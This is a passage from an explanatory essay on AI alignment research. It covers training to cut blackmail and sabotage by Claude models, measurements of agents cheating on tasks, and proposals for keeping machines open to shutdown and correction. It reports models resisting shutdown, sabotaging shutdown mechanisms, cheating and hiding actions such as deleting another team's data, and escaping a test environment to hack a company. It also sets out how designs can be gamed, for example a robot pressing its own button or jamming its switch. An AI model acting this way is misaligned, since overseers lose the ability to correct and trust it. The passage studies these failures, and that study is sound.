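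Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the model misbehaved mainly because of a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools and took no actions. When the model was given a dramatic story about an AI, it seemed to continue the story as such stories usually go. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

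They then compared ways of closing the gap, using the average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of dilemma (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime):

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same, with answers that also explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
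| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The advice data contained only conversations, and the user was always the one with the dilemma. Yet training on it worked as well as the best training on near-copies of the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and did better on a broader, separate assessment of the model's behaviour. Training on near-copies improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate automated audits. That can make matters worse, because the test no longer reveals the remaining problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

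Training on texts about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and stories about admirable AIs also helped, cutting the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the training examples with the learned reward model that scores answers in Anthropic's RLHF, but this worked even less well than using the examples that gave 15 percent. The reward model had been trained on chats, and these situations were not chats. The researchers think that it, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

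In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models that received identical fine-tuning adopted different values because the documents they were trained on beforehand described different principles. As with the coffee robot's rug and sleeping baby, the fine-tuning examples fitted more than one explanation. Here the developers chose the earlier documents deliberately and used them to substantially reduce the same kinds of misbehaviour.

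Finding such remedies may also become easier. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models to address ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. For all ten, it found fixes that improved the chosen benchmarks without making the models less capable. The near-copies raise the question of whether those fixes work beyond their benchmarks.

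Anthropic's interpretability researchers are less optimistic about alignment training as a whole. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. I don't think this contradicts the May results. Kutasov and colleagues found that a few kinds of data carried over and several didn't, but they tested mostly small and medium-sized models and said they had no systematic evidence about how well the methods would work as models grew. They also didn't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

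Lindsey adds that poor generalisation is becoming harder to spot because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team has therefore moved much of its effort from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks to catching and explaining misbehaviour now.

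### Cheating on the job

Outsiders can now measure cheating better than any other misbehaviour. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

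| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary widely between models, which is encouraging because a model can evidently be highly capable without cheating often. One highly capable model cheated in only one run in 125 on these tasks, and the rates of two models from the same company differed by a factor of almost eight.

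Harder tests give less reassuring results. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of models' hacking skills. The rules set out what was allowed, and nobody prompted the models to break them. All five leading models cheated, as The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported, and when asked about it afterwards they called it wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its cheating rates as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

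Human feedback is probably not the main cause here, because developers now train agents heavily on tasks that a program can grade, and an agent that fools the program gets full marks. The fault is the same one that Wen and colleagues found in their students' simple tests, since in both cases a model earns reward for passing a check that stands in for doing the work. Cheating may also spread to other behaviour. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

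Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

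## What could keep a machine open to correction after it has learned?

OpenAI could simply replace GPT-4o, but a much more capable machine might be able to get in the way. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that would make a machine accept correction even when it is sure of its goal. People need this most when the learned goal is wrong, which gives a simple test for comparing the proposals:

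| Proposal | Does it survive an error in the learned goal? | What has to be right instead |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the machine unsure of its goal | Only if it still considers the true goal possible | The prior and the model of people |
| Compensate it for being shut down | Yes, but it may build other machines that ignore the switch | The way it calculates the compensation |
| Rank deference above the task | Yes | The score for deference |
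| Remove its preferences about how long it runs | Yes, as far as shutdown is concerned | The preferences that training produces |
| Teach it that people want to be obeyed | Yes, if the error is about something else | What it learned about obedience |
| Have it call a mentor in unfamiliar situations | Yes, if the harm would be new and simple to describe | The mentors |

### Keeping some doubt alive

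A broad prior lets the machine consider more goals, but evidence still narrows them down. Designers could slow this by having the machine assume that people's wishes change. Suppose the coffee robot knows exactly what its owner wanted yesterday, but allows a 1 percent chance that they have since changed their mind. Carrying on is worth 1 point if they haven't and −10 if they have. By the off-switch formula, the robot should wait for its owner's answer if the owner answers wrongly less than about 9 percent of the time. That threshold would be the same after a thousand days of learning, because the owner could still have changed their mind since the day before.

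This helps only with changes the designers thought of. A robot gardener that expects its owner's taste to drift between flowers and a lawn still won't consider that the owner might come to want a meadow. It may also prefer to learn of any change by watching its owner instead of asking.

A machine that stays uncertain has to plan around its uncertainty. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that does this in a Minecraft game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person can see the plan of the house, but both the person and the assistant can place or break blocks. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the game has ten types of block and over 20,000 possible actions.

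They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, the assistant couldn't yet predict what the person was building, so placing a block usually lost a point, and it learned to do almost nothing. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of actions, as the program AlphaZero does in chess, using these predictions to estimate the reward.

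| Assistant, working with a simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant | Actions the person needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| PPO, basic version | 0% | 203 |
| PPO, best version | 7% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27% | 158 |

The assistants' quality also depended on the simulated person they trained with. The best assistants were trained with a simulation that combined planning with imitation of five real players, and the worst with simulations that only tried to maximise reward. This is more evidence that a wrong model of people does damage.

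Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants, without knowing which was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. It also responded well to corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

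This is good evidence that an assistant can be more helpful if it keeps track of what it doesn't know. It has little bearing on deference after learning, because the game has no off switch and the person never tries to stop the assistant. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant never met a person who wanted something of a completely different kind. Laidlaw and colleagues do warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks, as in some of the PPO runs, might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

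### Compensating a machine for shutdown

Another approach is to give the machine a reason to accept shutdown that doesn't depend on what it thinks people want. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues list the requirements for such a design. The machine should shut down when somebody presses the shutdown button, and it should neither prevent people from pressing the button nor cause them to press it. Any machines it builds should obey the button too. When the button hasn't been pressed, the machine should carry out its normal task.

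They examined *utility indifference*, the idea from Stuart Armstrong that Carey also tried. The machine's score is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f if somebody does,

where U_N is the score for the normal task and U_S is a score for shutting down properly. The compensation f is

f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed].

Suppose the robot gardener expects 95 points from planting flowers and would get 1 point for shutting down. The compensation is 94, so the robot expects 95 points whether it plants or shuts down. If the flowers start to look more valuable, the compensation rises to match. Soares and colleagues prove that such a machine would not give up any amount of U_N, however small, to change the chance that somebody presses the button. The proof works for any U_N, so the robot is just as indifferent to the button if its owner really wanted a meadow.

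Unfortunately, the robot is also indifferent to whether shutdown works. Suppose the robot is a gardener writing software for a fleet of mowers, and making them stop when somebody presses the button would lower its gardening score by 0.01 points. The designers might set U_S to −1,000 if the mowers keep running after a shutdown. But the compensation then rises by as much as U_S falls, so the robot keeps its 0.01 points and writes the software without a way to stop the mowers.

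The formula can also reward the robot for pressing its own button. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The compensation then makes a press worth 10 as well.

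*Human Control* compares this with a later version called *causal indifference*. The machine chooses a plan by imagining two worlds, one in which the button is pressed and one in which it isn't, and ignores any effect the plan has on whether the button is pressed. The coin is equally likely to land heads in both worlds, so the arm gains nothing. Mowers that keep running score badly in the world where the button is pressed, so the robot has a reason to make them stop. But it still has no reason to keep its owner informed, and an owner who doesn't know anything is wrong won't press the button.

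*Human Control* proposes an algorithm that requires the machine to ensure that the person would ask it to stop whenever carrying on would be worse, that it would obey, and that stopping would do no harm. The machine can pursue any task within those limits. But "worse" and "harm" refer to the person's true reward, which the designers don't have.

### Putting deference first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine five separate scores instead of one:

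1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting for the person's approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch will work.
3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything it tells the person is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: a penalty for changing how well various other goals could still be achieved.
5. *Task*: the ordinary reward, with a fixed maximum and minimum.

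The machine multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1, and the task score must lie between −10 and 10. Acting without approval loses 2 × 73 = 146 points. The most it could gain in truthfulness, low impact and the task combined is 84 + 41 + 20 = 145, so the machine waits for approval. Nayebi proves that with suitable weights a machine playing one round will always wait, tell the truth and leave the switch working. The proof holds even if the task reward is wrong or the person makes mistakes.

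A machine that always waits for approval is safe but slow, like the household robot that asks before it picks up each mug. Asking permission also helps only if the person notices when to refuse, and Nayebi's proof that the machine benefits people assumes that the person does.

A further theorem covers many rounds and allows small errors in the scores, but it guarantees nothing for a machine that plans ahead. It requires weights that make each safety score outweigh anything the machine might gain later. The inequalities can be satisfied only if the discount factor is below 0.1, so that a reward one step away counts for less than a tenth of an immediate one. The theorem's upper limit on the chance of failure also grows more than tenfold with every extra step.

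Designers also need a way to produce the safety scores. For language models, Nayebi suggests learned or measured stand-ins, such as tests of factual accuracy, and describes the remaining difficulty as the ordinary machine learning problem of having good enough data. The same problem produced the robot with the spoon behind a person's head. A learned score for deference could be wrong in the same way, and a large weight would then make the machine pursue the mistake above everything else. Still, learning deference is a much narrower task than learning everything people want, and engineers could test for it separately.

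Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every machine that somebody has tampered with, whether it will ever break these rules. Checking such a machine's behaviour over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue for an even stricter ranking. Ordinary utilities are *Archimedean*, meaning that enough small gains can outweigh any large one. With a *non-Archimedean* utility, some things matter so much more that no amount of anything else can make up for them. Their machine first compares options by whether they follow the person's shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. It gives priority to following the instruction, whether that means shutting down or staying on, because a machine that simply valued being off would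 press its own button.

They cite an experiment that shows why a firm ranking might be useful. Several language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Developers put their most important instructions in a system prompt, which is supposed to override users' requests. Yet most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

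Soares and colleagues had noticed a problem with absolute priority ten years earlier. A machine that must preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else could spend its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. With the finite weights in the example above, a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of deferring is worth only about 0.0001 points, so the machine would continue its work.

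### Preferences with gaps

Suppose you can't choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a musician. If you considered them equally good, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would make you choose law. If you still can't choose, you neither prefer one career nor consider them equally good, and your preferences are *incomplete*.

Benavoli and colleagues point out that raters usually have to pick one of two answers even if they can't compare them. Their choices may then vary from day to day and look irrational to a machine that assumes every pair has a better option. In the off-switch game, a machine has less reason to defer to people who seem irrational. Letting raters answer "I can't compare these" would avoid this problem.

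The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to leave gaps in the machine's preferences. As Thorstad explains, Thornley had proved that under some standard assumptions about rational choice, a machine that prefers the likely results of staying on will try to prevent shutdown, and one that prefers the results of being off will try to cause it. *The Shutdown Problem* therefore proposes that the machine have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long before shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this condition POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories).

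Suppose the coffee robot will make 8 deliveries if it runs all day and 3 if its owner switches it off at noon, and the two are equally likely. It could give up one delivery to jam the switch and be sure of running all day. An ordinary robot compares 7 deliveries with an average of 5.5, so it jams the switch. A robot that satisfies POST and some other conditions that Thornley sets out compares full days with full days and half days with half days. Jamming the switch would mean 7 deliveries instead of 8 on a full day and 2 instead of 3 on a half day, so this robot leaves the switch alone.

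The robot would reason the same way if it were delivering something its owner hated. But the argument relies on resistance having some drawback for the robot. If jamming the switch saved time on every delivery, the robot would do it, much as the robot in Carey's example bypassed the button when it could use the parts.

To train such a machine, researchers lower its reward when it keeps choosing courses of action of the same length. It then learns to pick the length roughly at random and to do the task well whichever it picks. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* tested this on tasks the models had not trained on. Two small language models scored about 1.00 out of 1 for both usefulness and neutrality between lengths. Two agents trained from scratch scored around 0.75 on each measure, and were 11 and 18 percent more useful than agents with a conventional reward.

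These results are encouraging, but choosing at random between lengths is not the same as leaving an off switch alone when the machine has something to gain by interfering. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* says only that the first will "plausibly" lead to the second. Training could also produce a machine that is neutral in small tasks but not in large ones, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of finding the coin.

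A more theoretical objection is that people could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. If it has no preference between A and B, or between B and a slightly worse version of A, someone might persuade it to trade A for B and then B for the worse A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that such an agent can follow a rule that prevents it from being forced into these losses. Roughly, the agent remembers what it has turned down and refuses anything worse than those options.

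### Learning that people want to be obeyed

Paul Christiano, who led the early work on comparing video clips, thinks that people's wish to be obeyed would be one of the easier things for a machine to learn. A robot gardener might not know whether its owner would be happier with flowers or a meadow, but still predict that someone who presses the off switch wants it to turn off. Christiano proposes that machines act on what people want in the short term, including their wish to stay in control, instead of working out and pursuing people's long-term interests.

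A machine that helps people correct it could help fix its own small errors, so its designers would only need to get close enough to what they meant at the start. Suppose a machine gardener roughly understands that its owner wants to be able to correct it. It then has a reason to help the owner do so, and each correction improves its understanding. If it were instead devoted to a slightly wrong idea of the perfect garden, it would have a reason to protect that idea from its owner.

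The proposal passes the test if the machine is wrong about gardens, but not if it is wrong about obedience. The machine may learn to do what looks obedient to a rater, since nobody has a reliable measure of whether a machine is open to correction. Christiano accepts that learned deference can't by itself protect against failures of learning. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds that a machine that learns from people's amendments has an incentive to manipulate people into making amendments that make its score easier to raise. Yudkowsky worries that a machine might defer while it is less capable than people, then interpret the same principle differently once it is more capable.

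Experiments could settle some of this. Training on ethical advice nearly eliminated blackmail by Claude Sonnet 4 in dilemmas quite unlike the training examples, so some dispositions carry over to new situations. But that training covered ethics in general rather than openness to correction specifically. The researcher Max Harms has proposed making openness to correction a machine's only goal, so that it has no other goal to protect. According to Wilbin, Harms notes that essentially nobody has tested this in practice yet.

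### Calling a mentor

A machine could also stop relying on its learned goal in unfamiliar situations. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a machine that always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. It learns from experience that its usual behaviour earns good rewards, so it has little to gain and much to lose by trying something new. Whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor, either a person or a trusted program.

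Suppose L is 999 and the robot gardener is about to drain a well, which it has never seen anyone do. If it thinks there is a 0.2 percent chance of getting −999 from then on, its expected reward is at most 1 − 1,000 × 0.002 = −1, so it calls the mentor. It assigns some probability to this outcome because its prior includes every environment that a computer program can describe. One of them matches the real world until the first time a well runs dry and is terrible from then on, and nothing the robot has seen can rule it out.

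The prior gives more probability to environments with shorter descriptions, which leads to the main safety result. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise some event, and

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for a certain constant C, the machine's own planning will never cause that event before a mentor does. The event could be a catastrophe that nobody thought to mention in the reward. But each extra bit needed to describe it doubles the required L, and a larger L makes the machine more timid.

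Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the machine eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, nearly all of the time. The machine learns from its mentors by letting them take over at random moments, which become rarer only slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the proposed schedule would still have mentors in control about 70 percent of the time after a million steps.

The protection against new harms doesn't depend on the reward being right, so it does better on the test than most alternatives. But it doesn't prevent familiar mistakes. The robot that wrongly buys vanilla ice cream every week would never call anyone, because buying vanilla isn't new. The machine also can't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, and it might never achieve anything its mentors couldn't.

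So far this is only a theory, because no computer could run the machine exactly as Ebtekar and Cohen define it and they haven't tested an approximation. They also acknowledge that the machine might build a successor that lacks its caution. A mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.
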